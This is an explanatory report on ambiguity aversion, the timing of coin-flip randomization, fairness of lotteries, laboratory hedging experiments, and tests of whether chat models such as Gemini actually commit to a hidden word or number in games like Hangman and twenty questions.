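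This mistake is easy to make when developers train a model several times from different random starting values and publish the average of the copies' scores. Suppose nine copies out of ten always succeed (10 points) and the tenth always fails (0 points). The copies' tail scores average 9, but the worst tenth of all runs are all failures, so the pooled tail score is 0. If each customer gets a copy at random, the customers as a group face the pooled distribution, and 0 is the right score for them. A customer who already has her copy needs that copy's own score, which she can't work out from either figure.

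### A bet with unknown odds

Timing causes more difficulty when the evaluator can't put a single probability on an event. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns, each holding a total of 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each color, and the other could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball pays $100. He reported that most people don't mind which color they bet on, but prefer the known urn for either color. No single probability of red in the unknown urn fits these choices, because preferring the known urn for a bet on red suggests that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for a bet on black suggests the same about black.

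In one common model of this behavior, the evaluator considers a range of probabilities and assumes the worst. Suppose she knows that the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. If she bets on red, her worst chance of winning is 0.3, so the bet is worth 30. If she bets on black, the worst case is a 0.7 chance of red, so the bet is again worth 30. A bet on the known urn is worth 50.

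Now suppose that she flips a fair coin to choose her color. She could value this as a lottery over two bets, each worth 30, which makes it worth 30. Or she could go through the possible colors of the ball. If the ball is red, the coin has given her a one-half chance of having bet on red, which is worth 50, and the same holds if the ball is black. Scored state by state, the coin flip is worth 50. With *p* as the chance of red, the two calculations are

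$$\tfrac12\min_p 100p+\tfrac12\min_p 100(1-p)=30$$

$$\min_p\left[\tfrac12\cdot100p+\tfrac12\cdot100(1-p)\right]=50$$

In the upper line, *p* takes its worst value separately for each bet, 0.3 when she bets on red and 0.7 when she bets on black. In the lower line, both bets share one value of *p*, which cancels out. Taking the worst case separately can lower the total but never raise it, so the score as a lottery over bets never exceeds the state-by-state score. The upper line would accurately describe a bet against an opponent who saw the coin before filling the urn.

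The policy is the same in both calculations. Her chance of winning is one half whether the coin lands before or after the ball comes out. The two timings are therefore realization equivalent, but they may not be equally good.

### Raiffa's argument and the reversal of order

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin flip to argue in 1961 that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. In Saito's account, a bettor who faces the unknown urn can choose her color by flipping a fair coin, which gives her a one-half chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. The known urn offers the same chance, so she has no reason to pay more for it. Ellsberg acknowledges in a footnote that his questions never let people choose both a color and an urn freely, and that they might answer differently if they could flip a coin, as in some of Raiffa's experiments with students.

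Raiffa's argument assumes that flipping a coin before the ball is drawn is as good as flipping it afterwards. Anscombe and Aumann made this an explicit axiom in 1963. In their framework, a horse race with unknown odds comes first, and a roulette wheel with known odds then decides the prize. Their reversal-of-order axiom requires the evaluator to be indifferent between spinning the wheel before the race and after it, as long as her chances of each prize, given the winning horse, are the same either way. For the urn, the axiom means that choosing a color by coin flip must be worth 50, the same as a fifty-fifty lottery in each state.

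Many later economists adopted a simpler version of this framework, in which an option is a list of lotteries, one for each state. Such a list does not record when the coin lands, so the assumption about timing is built into the notation. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, mention this in a footnote and describe an alternative setup that avoids the assumption.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, accept part of Raiffa's argument. Choosing a color by coin is realization equivalent to an ordinary coin toss for $100, so someone who cares only about consequences should be indifferent between them. In their view, this doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. An unrandomized bet on either color can still be worth 30 to her and choosing by coin worth 50, because the coin replaces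 unknown odds with known ones.

### When the coin lands before the ball comes out

Saito replies that the bettor's position after the coin lands also matters. By then she holds an ordinary bet with unknown odds, and the flip that protected her expected payoff beforehand no longer protects it.

He therefore replaces reversal of order with a weaker axiom based on two comparisons. The first compares lotteries state by state, as Raiffa did. The second compares them branch by branch, using the value of what the bettor would hold after each result of the coin. The axiom requires indifference between two lotteries only if they tie on both comparisons. For example, compare the coin-chosen bet with a plain coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, whatever the color of the ball. The two are identical state by state. But the coin-chosen bet leaves her with something worth 30 after either result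 of the coin, while the plain coin leaves her with a sure 100 or a sure 0, which average 50. The axiom therefore allows her to prefer the plain coin.

Saito's formula gives weight δ to the state-by-state score and 1 − δ to the branch-by-branch score. The coin-chosen bet is then worth

$$50\,\delta+30\,(1-\delta)=30+20\,\delta$$

Reversal of order holds only if δ is 1. If δ is 0, flipping the coin has no benefit, and if δ is negative, the evaluator dislikes having to flip it. Saito notes that game theorists had assumed that δ is either 0 or 1, and that each value gives unintuitive predictions in some games. People also seem to differ. In *Randomize at your own Risk* (2022), about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single problem, and the other half considered each choice separately.

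Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, reverse the standard framework and assume that the coin lands first. Their argument uses a bet that wins on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it is black:

| | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | $0 |
| Tails | $0 | $100 |

Each column is a fair coin toss, so evaluating column by column gives 50. Each row is a bet on one color with unknown odds, so evaluating row by row gives 30. The standard framework evaluates by column and treats the bet as a coin toss that determines which color to bet on, which looks like a useful hedge. But the same bet can also be described as a draw from the urn that determines whether to bet on heads or tails. Those two bets have known odds, so the draw only adds ambiguity. Monet and Vergopoulos argue that someone averse to ambiguity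 could reasonably object to this, and that the objection can't be expressed in the standard framework.

They also prove that the order makes no difference if the rows rise and fall together. If heads gives a $100 bet on red and tails gives a $50 bet on red, both rows are worst when red is rare, and the value is 22.5 either way. In policy evaluation, the timing of the draw therefore affects the worst-case score only if different plans do badly in different environments, such as with different users.

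The coin can also remove part of the ambiguity. In the model in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), nature chooses a set of possible probabilities before the agent moves and picks one probability from that set afterwards. Suppose someone has already chosen one of two urns. The chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.5 in the first urn and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the second, and the exact chance is fixed only after the coin lands. In the first urn, a bet on red is worth 30 at worst and a bet on black is worth 50 at worst, so a coin flip between the two bets is worth 40. The flip is also worth 40 in the second urn. The coin therefore protects the bettor from not knowing which urn she faces, but not from how the exact chance is fixed after it lands.

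| How the evaluator treats the coin | Bet on one color | Color chosen by coin |
|---|---|---|
| State by state (Raiffa, reversal of order) | 30 | 50 |
| Coin first (Monet and Vergopoulos) | 30 | 30 |
| Weighted (Saito) | 30 | 30 + 20δ |
| Part of the uncertainty settled beforehand (Ke and Zhang) | 30 | 40 |

If the rules allow it, the bettor can put half of her stake on each color. She then gets $50 whichever color is drawn, and there is no coin toss whose timing could matter. Dean and Ortoleva define hedging in a similar way, as mixing prizes instead of chances.

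### Plans that are best only in advance

Kuhn's theorem holds whatever criterion the evaluator uses, but one useful consequence of it depends on expected utility. A plan that is best at the outset remains best in every situation the player expects to reach with positive probability, so an evaluator can check the plan as a whole or one decision at a time. *A note on Kuhn's Theorem with ambiguity averse players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) shows that this can fail when a player considers a range of probabilities, assumes the worst of them, and updates each by Bayes' rule.

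In their example, player 1 chooses *L*, *R* or *O*. *O* ends the game and costs player 2 one point. After *L* or *R*, player 2 chooses *M* or *N* without knowing which of the two was played. Her payoffs are

| | *M* | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| after *L* | 0 | 101 |
| after *R* | 101 | 100 |

Suppose she believes that player 1 chooses *R* with probability at least 0.9 and doesn't know how the remaining 0.1 is divided. Before the game, the worst case is that all of it goes to *O*, where her choice makes no difference. She should therefore prepare for *R* by planning to play *M*, which guarantees an average of 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 = 90.8, compared with 89.9 for *N*.

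When her turn comes, she knows that player 1 did not choose *O*. The worst case for *M* is now a 0.1 chance of *L*, where it earns nothing, so *M* is worth 0.9 × 101 = 90.9. *N* is worth at least 100. She does best to play *M* with probability 1/102 and *N* otherwise, almost the opposite of her plan. She moves only once, so her mixed and behavior strategies are the same, and the change comes entirely from the criterion.

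One remedy is to widen her beliefs until they are "rectangular", meaning they include every combination of a possible chance of *O* with a possible chance of *R* given that *O* didn't happen. She must then also consider probabilities of 0.1 for *O*, 0.09 for *L* and 0.81 for *R*, although she was sure that the probability of *R* was at least 0.9. With these wider beliefs, *M* guarantees only 81.7 in advance, while *N* still guarantees 89.9. Her advance plan now agrees with her later choice, but only because she considers a case she had ruled out. Aryal and Stauber also give a three-player game where this remedy fails if two players must hold the same beliefs about the third and treat their opponents' choices as independent.

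Rectangularity also matters when the unknown odds belong to the player's own randomizing device. *Kuhn's Theorem for Extensive Form Ellsberg Games* shows that one-time and step-by-step draws with such devices are equivalent only if the one-time draw is rectangular. Suppose an assistant uses the same biased coin for two answers, and the coin's chance of "formal" is either 0.3 or 0.7. Listing the two possible chances separately for each answer would also allow 0.3 for one and 0.7 for the other, which this coin can't produce.

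An auditor who certifies a plan in advance by its worst-case score therefore can't assume that an agent applying the same criterion at each step will follow the plan.

### One prize and two people

The disagreement about the urn has a close parallel in questions of fairness, with people in place of colors. Suppose a clinic's scheduling assistant has one urgent appointment left and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need. It can give the appointment to Ann or flip a coin to choose between them. If the evaluator thinks it equally good for either patient to get the appointment, the two policies have the same expected value. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this to criticize judging social arrangements by expected utility. He argued that the coin is better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

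When a good can't be divided, giving people equal chances with a coin flip is attractive because it treats equal claims equally and leaves no room for favoritism or bribery. But after the flip, one patient has an appointment and the other has none, exactly as if the assistant had chosen without a coin. Bob is just as ill as he would be if he had never had a chance. Consistency is also a problem, because if flipping is better than giving the appointment to Ann, it still seems better after the coin has picked her. The assistant would then keep flipping and never give the appointment to anyone. The natural reply is that Bob has already had his chance, but this requires the evaluator to count past chances as well as what can still happen.

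Equality of results concerns what people actually end up with. Its weakness is that it is fully satisfied when no one gets the appointment, so the evaluator also has to give weight to the total benefit.

Equality of chances and equality of results can rank policies differently even when every patient has the same chance of treatment. Suppose one policy flips a coin to choose which of the two patients to treat, while another flips a coin to treat both or neither. Under both policies, each patient has a one-half chance of treatment and the expected number treated is one. Equality of chances ranks the policies equally, but equality of results favors treating both or neither. Saito's *Preference for randomization* analyzes fairness and ambiguity in one framework, in which a lottery over options can equalize people's prospects before the draw but not their results after it, just as it can hedge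 against ambiguity only before the draw. As with the urn, a single parameter sets how much the evaluator values the lottery.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Designers of learning systems face this choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns from several kinds of reward at once. Each run produces a list of returns, such as (10, 0) if Ann gets 10 and Bob gets 0, and a utility function turns the list into one score. The designers can average the lists over many runs and score the average (the scalarized expected return), or score each run and average the scores (the expected scalarized return).

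Suppose the utility function takes the smaller of the two numbers, so that a policy does well only if both people do.

| Policy | Average first, then score | Score each run, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Half (10, 0), half (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The randomized policy wins if the designers average the returns before applying the utility function, because its average is (5, 5), but it loses if they score each run separately, because each run leaves one of the two people with nothing. If the utility function were a plain average of the two people's returns, the randomized policy would win 5 to 4 in either order.

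Realization-equivalent policies still tie under both methods, because both use only the distribution of results over runs. But policies that are equivalent on a single day can score very differently if a run covers a longer period. Suppose the assistant allocates a prize worth 10 every day for 1,000 days between the same two people. If it flips one coin at the start to decide who gets every prize, the other person gets nothing. If it flips a new coin every day, the person who does worse can expect about 4,870 in total, or 4.87 a day, which is better than a steady 4. Taking turns is better still, because each person averages exactly 5 a day.

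The order also affects how a program has to learn. Many standard methods work backwards from the end of a task and add up expected rewards, assuming that a reward is worth the same whatever came before. That assumption fails when the score of a run is the smaller of two people's totals. Suppose there are two prizes of 10 to give out, one after the other. Flipping a fair coin for each prize gives each person one prize half the time, for an average score of 5. A policy that flips once and gives the second prize to whoever lost always scores 10. Each person's average total is 10 under both policies, so a designer who averages the totals before taking the smaller one would see no difference. To learn the better policy, the program has to keep track of who has received what.

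### Choosing a criterion

A useful rule is to ask what the affected party faces at the moment that matters to them. If the harm to Bob is going without treatment, that moment comes after the flip, and the relevant standard is equality of results. If his complaint is that the clinic always puts Ann first, the fairness of the draw matters, so he should care about equality of chances.

The rule can also settle a dispute about ambiguity. Suppose an operator has one plan that works only for beginners and another that works only for experts, and each user served well is worth 100 points. The share of beginners is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the operator draws one plan for the whole year, her average could be as low as 30. If she draws a plan for each conversation, her average will be close to 50 whatever the share of beginners. Drawing each time therefore hedges her average, although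 each user still has only a one-half chance of good service.

Monet and Vergopoulos point out that many decision problems leave open whether the uncertain event comes before or after the draw, and they see no general argument for either order. An evaluator who assumes the worst can report both scores and use the lottery-over-plans score as the cautious one, since it is never higher than the state-by-state score.

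## Experiments on whether people use a coin flip as a hedge

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people hedge against unknown odds by letting a coin flip choose their bet, and whether the timing of the flip affects their choices. So far, the timing has had little measurable effect, but the way experimenters pay their subjects has had a large effect.

### Two bets on one ball

In *Hedging and Ambiguity*, Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016) showed people in Heidelberg a bag of 24 blue and yellow marbles in unknown proportion. Each person placed two bets on the color of a single marble, one that counted if a coin landed heads and one that counted if it landed tails. The bet that counted paid €5 if it was correct. Someone who bet on blue both times faced the unknown odds, while someone who bet on blue for heads and yellow for tails had hedged. The experimenters enforced the result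 of the flip, so nobody could switch bets afterward.

Three groups made the same decision under different orders of events:

| Order of events | People | Prediction if timing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, draw the marble, flip the coin | 60 | Most hedging, since the coin gives even odds for either color |
| Decide, flip the coin, draw the marble | 58 | Less hedging, since the odds are still unknown once the coin lands |
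| Flip the coin under a cup, decide, reveal the coin, draw the marble | 60 | Least hedging, since the coin has already settled which bet counts |

If people satisfy reversal of order (indifference to whether the coin or the marble comes first), all three groups should hedge equally often.

About a third of the first group hedged, and the rates in the other groups were not significantly different. But with about 60 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is roughly 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing.

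Two of the four possible pairs of bets are hedges, so random choice would have produced 50 percent hedging, but only 33 percent of people hedged. The layout of the form may explain part of the shortfall, because anyone who ticked the top box both times bet on blue twice, which is not a hedge. When Oechssler and colleagues reordered the boxes for 57 new people so that the top boxes formed a hedge, 44 percent hedged, which is not significantly more than the original 33 percent.

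The choices are hard to interpret because the hedge paid no more than the other bets. Someone who thinks the colors equally likely and doesn't mind ambiguity is indifferent among the four pairs, so she may choose a hedge without wanting one, while someone who suspects that blue is more common has a good reason to bet on it twice.

The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019), again reports little hedging and no sign that the order matters. In a 2021 draft of *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li object that about half of the participants in that experiment hedged, whatever their attitude to ambiguity, which random choice would also produce. They also describe a 2011 experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse people preferred to randomize.

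### Bets that nobody should choose

*Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2019) removed the ties by giving the bets different prizes. In the experiment, 124 students at the University of Arizona chose one of six bets. For most of the students, a correct bet on a color paid $21, a correct bet on a coin paid $20, and a hedge that combined the two paid $22. The ball was drawn before the coin was flipped.

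Once the ball is drawn, the hedge is a fair coin toss for $22 and the plain coin bet is a fair coin toss for $20. Anyone who compares the bets state by state should therefore never choose the plain coin, but 43 of the 124 students (35 percent) chose it. Another 42 chose a hedge, and 39 chose a color. These figures include 31 students for whom the hedge paid $21 and the color bet paid $22, so the plain coin was still worse than the hedge for them.

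Oechssler and Roomets use a questionnaire to argue that the almost even three-way split was not the result of guesswork. Students who showed ambiguity aversion in a hypothetical three-color problem were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the plain coin, and those who chose it tended to mention safety or known odds. Hedging had no clear connection with ambiguity aversion.

One possible explanation is that a student treats each combination of ball and coin as a separate unknown. She might fear that blue is unlikely when the coin lands heads and that yellow is unlikely when it lands tails. The hedge would then seem as ambiguous to her as a bet on one color. This explanation is possible but not well supported, because fewer than 5 percent of the students discussed such combinations when they explained their choices.

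A simpler possibility is that many students didn't notice that the hedge gave them even odds. If so, the Heidelberg result is weaker evidence for reversal of order than it seems, because people who don't notice the hedge won't use it whether the coin comes first or last.

### Explaining the hedge

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) tested whether explanations change people's choices. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, could win $10 by betting on the color of a ball. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, so a bet on white won 49 percent of the time. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Some groups could also let a coin choose between green and yellow after the draw, which won 50 percent of the time whatever the proportion and so was slightly better than betting on white. Each student made only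 one paid choice.

Before choosing, some students watched short videos. A "ball-first" video went through the possible colors of the ball and showed that the coin wins half the time in each case. This is Raiffa's argument. A "coin-first" video gave the reply to it, going through heads and tails and showing that the chance of winning is unknown after either. Neither video recommended a bet. Students without a coin option heard about an imaginary coin instead.

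| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option available | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Ball-first | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Coin-first | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The last row is the best evidence that ambiguity aversion is a considered preference. After hearing both arguments, most students bet on white, with its known 49 percent chance, when they had no real coin, but only 23 percent did so when the experimenter offered to flip one. Someone who dislikes unknown odds should behave this way. If the white bets were mistakes, a balanced explanation should have made them rarer in both settings.

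There are also several reasons for doubt. The videos contained no new information about the payoffs, so if they changed people's choices, some people hadn't fully understood the problem beforehand. The direction of the change also depended on the explanation. Without a coin option, 27 percent bet on white after the ball-first video alone and 58 percent after both videos, compared with the original 45 percent. Neither figure differs significantly from 45 percent at the 5 percent level. Kuzmics and colleagues also say they thought of comparing the 58 percent with the 23 percent only after seeing the data.

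Drawing students' attention to the coin may affect their choices as much as the arguments about it do. After the coin-first video, 41 percent of students chose the coin, compared with 26 percent after no video, even though that video presents the case against the coin. With about 50 people per group, this difference could be due to chance. Among students without a coin option, 17 percent said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3 percent of those who had the option.

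The 23 percent who still chose white when offered the coin are a problem for every theory of ambiguity aversion, even those in which timing matters, because the coin flip came after the draw. The experiment gives good evidence that many people will accept a hedge if somebody explains it and carries it out for them. It gives weaker evidence on whether their choices without a hedge reflect a settled preference.

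### Paying for a coin flip

People sometimes want to randomize even when they know all the odds. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, a 2015 working paper published in 2017, Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, a four-sided die paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens in one lottery and 32, 45, 45 or 56 in the other. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. For one token, or five cents, a student could have the computer flip a coin to choose between them.

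Someone who maximizes expected utility would never buy the flip, but 29 percent of the students bought it at least once. When neither lottery was clearly better, 24 percent paid for a flip at least once, compared with 4 percent when one lottery was better whatever the student's taste for risk.

Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students the same question three times in a row, and told them so in advance. In this part, 71 percent changed their answer at least once. Only one round from this and an earlier set of questions counted for payment, so a student who chose one lottery twice and the other once had in effect built her own lottery over the two. Most of those who switched said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. On hard questions, they typically took seven seconds over the first answer and two over each repetition, so they were probably not rethinking the problem.

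Later researchers disagree about the motive. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found the same persistent switching and concluded that difficulty and mental load do not explain it. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people repeat choices twenty times in four kinds of task and found that 52 percent mixed their answers in all four, while 17 percent never did. But Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations, and attributes most mixing to chance variation in people's choices and only a small part to a taste for mixtures. A purchased coin flip is harder to attribute to such variation, although it cost only five cents.

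### How random payment can hide ambiguity aversion

In many experiments, people answer several questions and the experimenter pays for one of them, chosen at random. Experimenters do this to stop people from spreading their risks across questions. If the experimenter paid for both a bet on blue and a bet on yellow on the same draw, anyone could make both bets and be sure of winning one. Random payment removes that guarantee, but it also introduces a coin flip that people can use as a hedge.

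Baillon and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their subjects saw a known bag with one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag with two chips that could each be either color. In the red question, they chose between €10 if a red chip came out of the known bag and €10.20 if one came out of the unknown bag. The blue question offered the same choice for a blue chip. Someone who chooses the known bag gives up 20 cents to avoid the unknown odds, so she is strictly averse to ambiguity.

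Suppose such a person answers both questions and a die decides which one counts. If she chooses the unknown bag both times, she wins €10.20 with probability one half, whichever chip comes out. If she chooses the known bag both times, she has the same chance of winning only €10. She should therefore choose the unknown bag twice if she considers the questions together, and she will look as if she doesn't mind ambiguity, but she will choose the known bag twice if she considers them separately.

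Baillon and colleagues assigned 434 people to five groups. In the control group, each person picked a color and answered only the question about that color, and 50 percent chose the known bag. In the other groups, people answered two or six questions and were paid for one chosen at random. Only 25 to 29 percent chose the known bag for both colors in the questions with the 20-cent difference. Random payment therefore reduced measured ambiguity aversion by nearly half.

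Random answers could produce a similar drop, since a guesser chooses the known bag half the time when asked one question but chooses it both times only a quarter of the time when asked two. But guessing can't explain the whole effect. Guessers would give all four combinations of answers equally often, and only 15 of the 174 people asked two questions gave the rarest combination (unknown for red, known for blue). If guessing was no more common in the control group, it accounts for at most about 9 of the 23 percentage points.

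The timing of the random selection again made little difference. Some people drew a sealed envelope containing the question that would count before they answered, while for others a die selected the question after the chips were drawn. The share who chose the known bag twice was 28.7 percent with the envelope and 25.3 percent with the later die. In the 2021 draft, Baillon and colleagues say this surprised them because they had expected the envelope to make people consider each question separately.

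A follow-up tested the theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, in which a coin flip offers no protection if the unknown bag is filled afterwards. Two groups picked their envelopes before the experimenter filled the bag. Under these theories, they should have shown as much ambiguity aversion as people who faced a single question, but they showed 11 percentage points less. This suggests some people still hedged, but the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.093), partly because the pandemic ended the study at 215 people instead of the planned 320.

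These results are closer to the Heidelberg ones than they first appear. If half of all people are averse to ambiguity and half of those hedge, about a quarter of everyone hedges. In Heidelberg a third did, including an unknown number who chose a hedge because they were indifferent.

### Collecting human judgments

The same problem could arise when people judge a randomized assistant. For example, the operator has one plan that works only for beginners and another that works only for experts, but she doesn't know what share of her users each group makes up. To find out whether people mind this uncertainty, she asks each rater to make one choice for each plan. The rater can bet €10.20 that the plan will satisfy the next user, or €10 that an older assistant, known to satisfy exactly half of all users, will.

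If the operator pays for one answer chosen at random, a rater who dislikes unknown odds can bet on the new plan both times. She then wins with probability one half, whoever the next user is. The random payment has removed the uncertainty, but the operator will conclude that the uncertainty doesn't bother her. This example extends a result about colored chips to a new setting, so the size of the effect in this setting is unknown. Random payment does no harm for raters who maximize expected utility.

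The safest design gives each rater a single paid decision and compares groups of raters. A small bonus on the uncertain option, like the extra 20 cents, distinguishes aversion from indifference. The rater should also choose which side of the uncertain event to bet on. Otherwise, she might avoid the uncertain option because she thinks her side is less likely.

This design needs nearly 400 raters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 40 percent. It also can't identify raters who like ambiguity, since a rater who picks the uncertain option may just be confident about one side.

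An operator who needs several answers from each rater has no proven way to reduce hedging. Paying for every answer allows a more complete hedge, and neither the sealed envelope nor a longer list of questions reduced hedging in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. They suggest putting the questions on separate pages or placing unrelated questions between them, but did not test either.

When an evaluator repeats a question to check a rater's reliability, changed answers may not be errors, because the rater may be diversifying deliberately. In one treatment, Agranov and colleagues paid all twenty repetitions according to a single draw. This removes one motive for switching, the mistaken belief that a win for one option makes the other more likely to win next time.

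Most of these experiments used students and small prizes, usually between €5 and about $20. Even the 20-cent bonus doesn't detect anyone who would give up less than 2 percent of the prize to avoid ambiguity. Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one question with ten times the usual stakes, so that students at the California Institute of Technology could win up to $45, and 13 of the 26 still changed their answers. That test used known odds and no paid coin, so it doesn't show how people hedge against ambiguity when more is at stake. Professional raters may also discuss their work. Kuzmics and colleagues cite several studies in which discussion tended to make people more neutral toward ambiguity, so a panel that confers may answer differently from the same people working alone.

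## Language models that settle a secret only when asked

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers a chat model that answers the questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model need not pick one. It can generate each answer to fit the earlier answers and, when the user gives up, name any object that fits them all.

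They suggest regenerating the final answer as a check. A model that had settled on an object at the start would name the same one every time, while a model that generates the object at the reveal will sometimes name a different one that fits just as well.

Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a classroom version of this check that lets students return to an earlier question and ask it again with the same history. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had said that its object was man-made and was then asked whether the object was relatively small. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The original game continued from a yes and ended at a lamp, while a game continued from a no ended at a car.

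### Two hosts with the same transcripts

A smaller game shows what a user can and can't detect. The secret is a number from 1 to 4. The user asks whether it is above 2 and then asks for the number. An "early host" draws one of the four numbers with equal probability before the first question and answers truthfully. A "late host" answers yes or no with equal probability and picks a number only when asked for it, choosing with equal probability between the two that fit its first answer.

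The four possible transcripts (yes and 3, yes and 4, no and 1, no and 2) each have probability ¼ with either host. The early host makes a one-time draw, and the late host is its step-by-step counterpart under the conversion formula.

The late host can't use a fair coin for every question. If the user starts with "is it 1?", the host has to say yes with probability ¼. To get the right probability for any question, the host can draw a random number that fits the conversation so far, answer as if it were the secret, and then discard it. A host that does this at every turn gives each answer with the same probability as the early host, even if the user adapts her questions to the answers, so she couldn't tell the two apart even over a thousand separate games.

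Suppose she copies the conversation after a "yes", then asks "is it 3?" in one copy and "is it 4?" in the other.

| Answers in the two copies | Early host | Late host |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to 3 only | ½ | ¼ |
| Yes to 4 only | ½ | ¼ |
| Yes to both | 0 | ¼ |
| Yes to neither | 0 | ¼ |

In each copy, both hosts say yes half the time, so she can tell them apart only by comparing the copies. The late host's answers differ between copies in half of all forks, so the chance of not detecting it in five forked games is about 3 percent.

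Realization equivalence applies to one course of play, and no single conversation contains both of these follow-ups at the same point. An evaluator could treat the two copies as one larger course of play, but the late host answers in each copy without seeing the other, like the assistant that forgot its first answer. Kuhn's theorem therefore no longer guarantees a match.

Fixing the seed doesn't turn a late host into an early one. If the sampler uses the same random number in both copies, and "yes" takes up the lower half of the line in each, the late host says yes to both questions or to neither. The seed determines the answer to every possible question, but those answers need not all be consistent with one secret number.

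Real models also have favorite numbers, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) strengthens these preferences. A favorite number makes a late host harder to detect. If the host picks 3 with probability 0.9 after a "yes", it says yes in exactly one copy with probability 0.82 and passes all of five forks with probability 0.37.

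### The Hangman theorem

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word, and the player guesses letters and learns where each one appears. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an ordinary chat model can't host this game properly, and they offer a proof.

Baldelli and colleagues' theorem is about a public-only chat agent, whose replies depend only on the visible conversation, possibly with some randomness. As the host of a game, the agent is supposed to choose a secret privately at the start and then use a fixed rule to determine each reply from the secret and the conversation. They define two properties a host should have. Hidden-state consistency means that, for some fixed secret, every reply is the one the rule prescribes. Public underdetermination means that at least one other secret still fits the conversation until the rules of the game single one out.

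The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose that "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses Z. The host must show two Zs if the secret is "puzzle" and say there are none if it is "planet". A public-only agent receives the same conversation in either case, so it gives each reply with the same probability in both. It therefore can't guarantee the correct reply in both cases, even if it randomizes.

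The following objection is original to this report. The proof assumes that a true secret exists outside the conversation, but a public-only host has none. The late host in the number game is a public-only agent, yet it has both properties as Baldelli and colleagues define them. If it answers yes and then reveals 3, a host with the secret 3 would have given the same replies. Until the reveal, 4 also fitted the conversation. The late host ignores the instruction to choose at the start, but neither property requires it to follow that instruction.

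A host that always plays "planet" is another counterexample. It has no private memory, its replies always fit one word, the conversation leaves other words possible until the letters rule them out, and it passes every fork test. A less predictable host could compute its word from the exact wording of the user's opening message, if it could reliably repeat the computation at every turn.

The proof shows that a public-only agent's replies can't depend on a secret that varies between games while the conversation stays the same. This matters to someone who can compare several continuations of a game or check the secret against an outside record. A player with only one conversation can't use this result to tell whether the host chose the secret at the start or only when asked.

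### When losing the secret is a failure of recall

Forgetting a secret violates perfect recall only if picking the secret was a move in the game, and the pick counts as a move only if something else in the game depends on it. If a host picks a number early but never records it, the number is only an internal random draw. If the host then loses the number and draws another that fits the transcript so far, every transcript keeps the same probability.

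Baldelli and colleagues observed similar behavior in Google's Gemini 3. The summary of its private reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY" at the first turn. By the next turn that choice was gone, and when the user guessed A, new reasoning settled on "JUNGLE" and the model answered that there was no A. The user saw six blanks and a truthful-looking answer, exactly what they would have seen if the word had been "JUNGLE" from the start.

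Suppose instead that the host must give its number to a referee before the first question, and the referee later compares this record with the host's answers. Choosing the number is now a move that affects the outcome. A host that forgets the number can't tell which of its own moves led to the current situation, so it lacks perfect recall. Its answer to "is it above 2?" matches the record only half the time and its final number only a quarter of the time, whereas the answers of a host that remembers always match.

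Gemini 3 proposed creating such a record by printing a hash of the word, a short code that anyone who knows the word can recompute. The hash would let players check that the host hadn't changed the word, but it wouldn't help the host remember the word. A player could also find the word by hashing every entry in a dictionary, so the host would need to add a random string to the word before hashing it and keep both private.

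### Forked games of Hangman and diagnosis

To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues used a program to play the guesser. After four turns, they forked the conversation into six copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the other five they asked whether it was a different candidate word. All five candidates fitted the conversation so far, and one was the word the model gave in the first copy. They counted a run as consistent if the model confirmed that word, rejected the other four and hadn't already given the secret away.

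They also ran a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and answers questions about symptoms. They tested four open-weight models, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of agent. The table gives the lowest and highest consistency rates among the four models.

| What the agent can draw on | Hangman | Diagnosis |
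|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four systems that store and retrieve past messages | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All of its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
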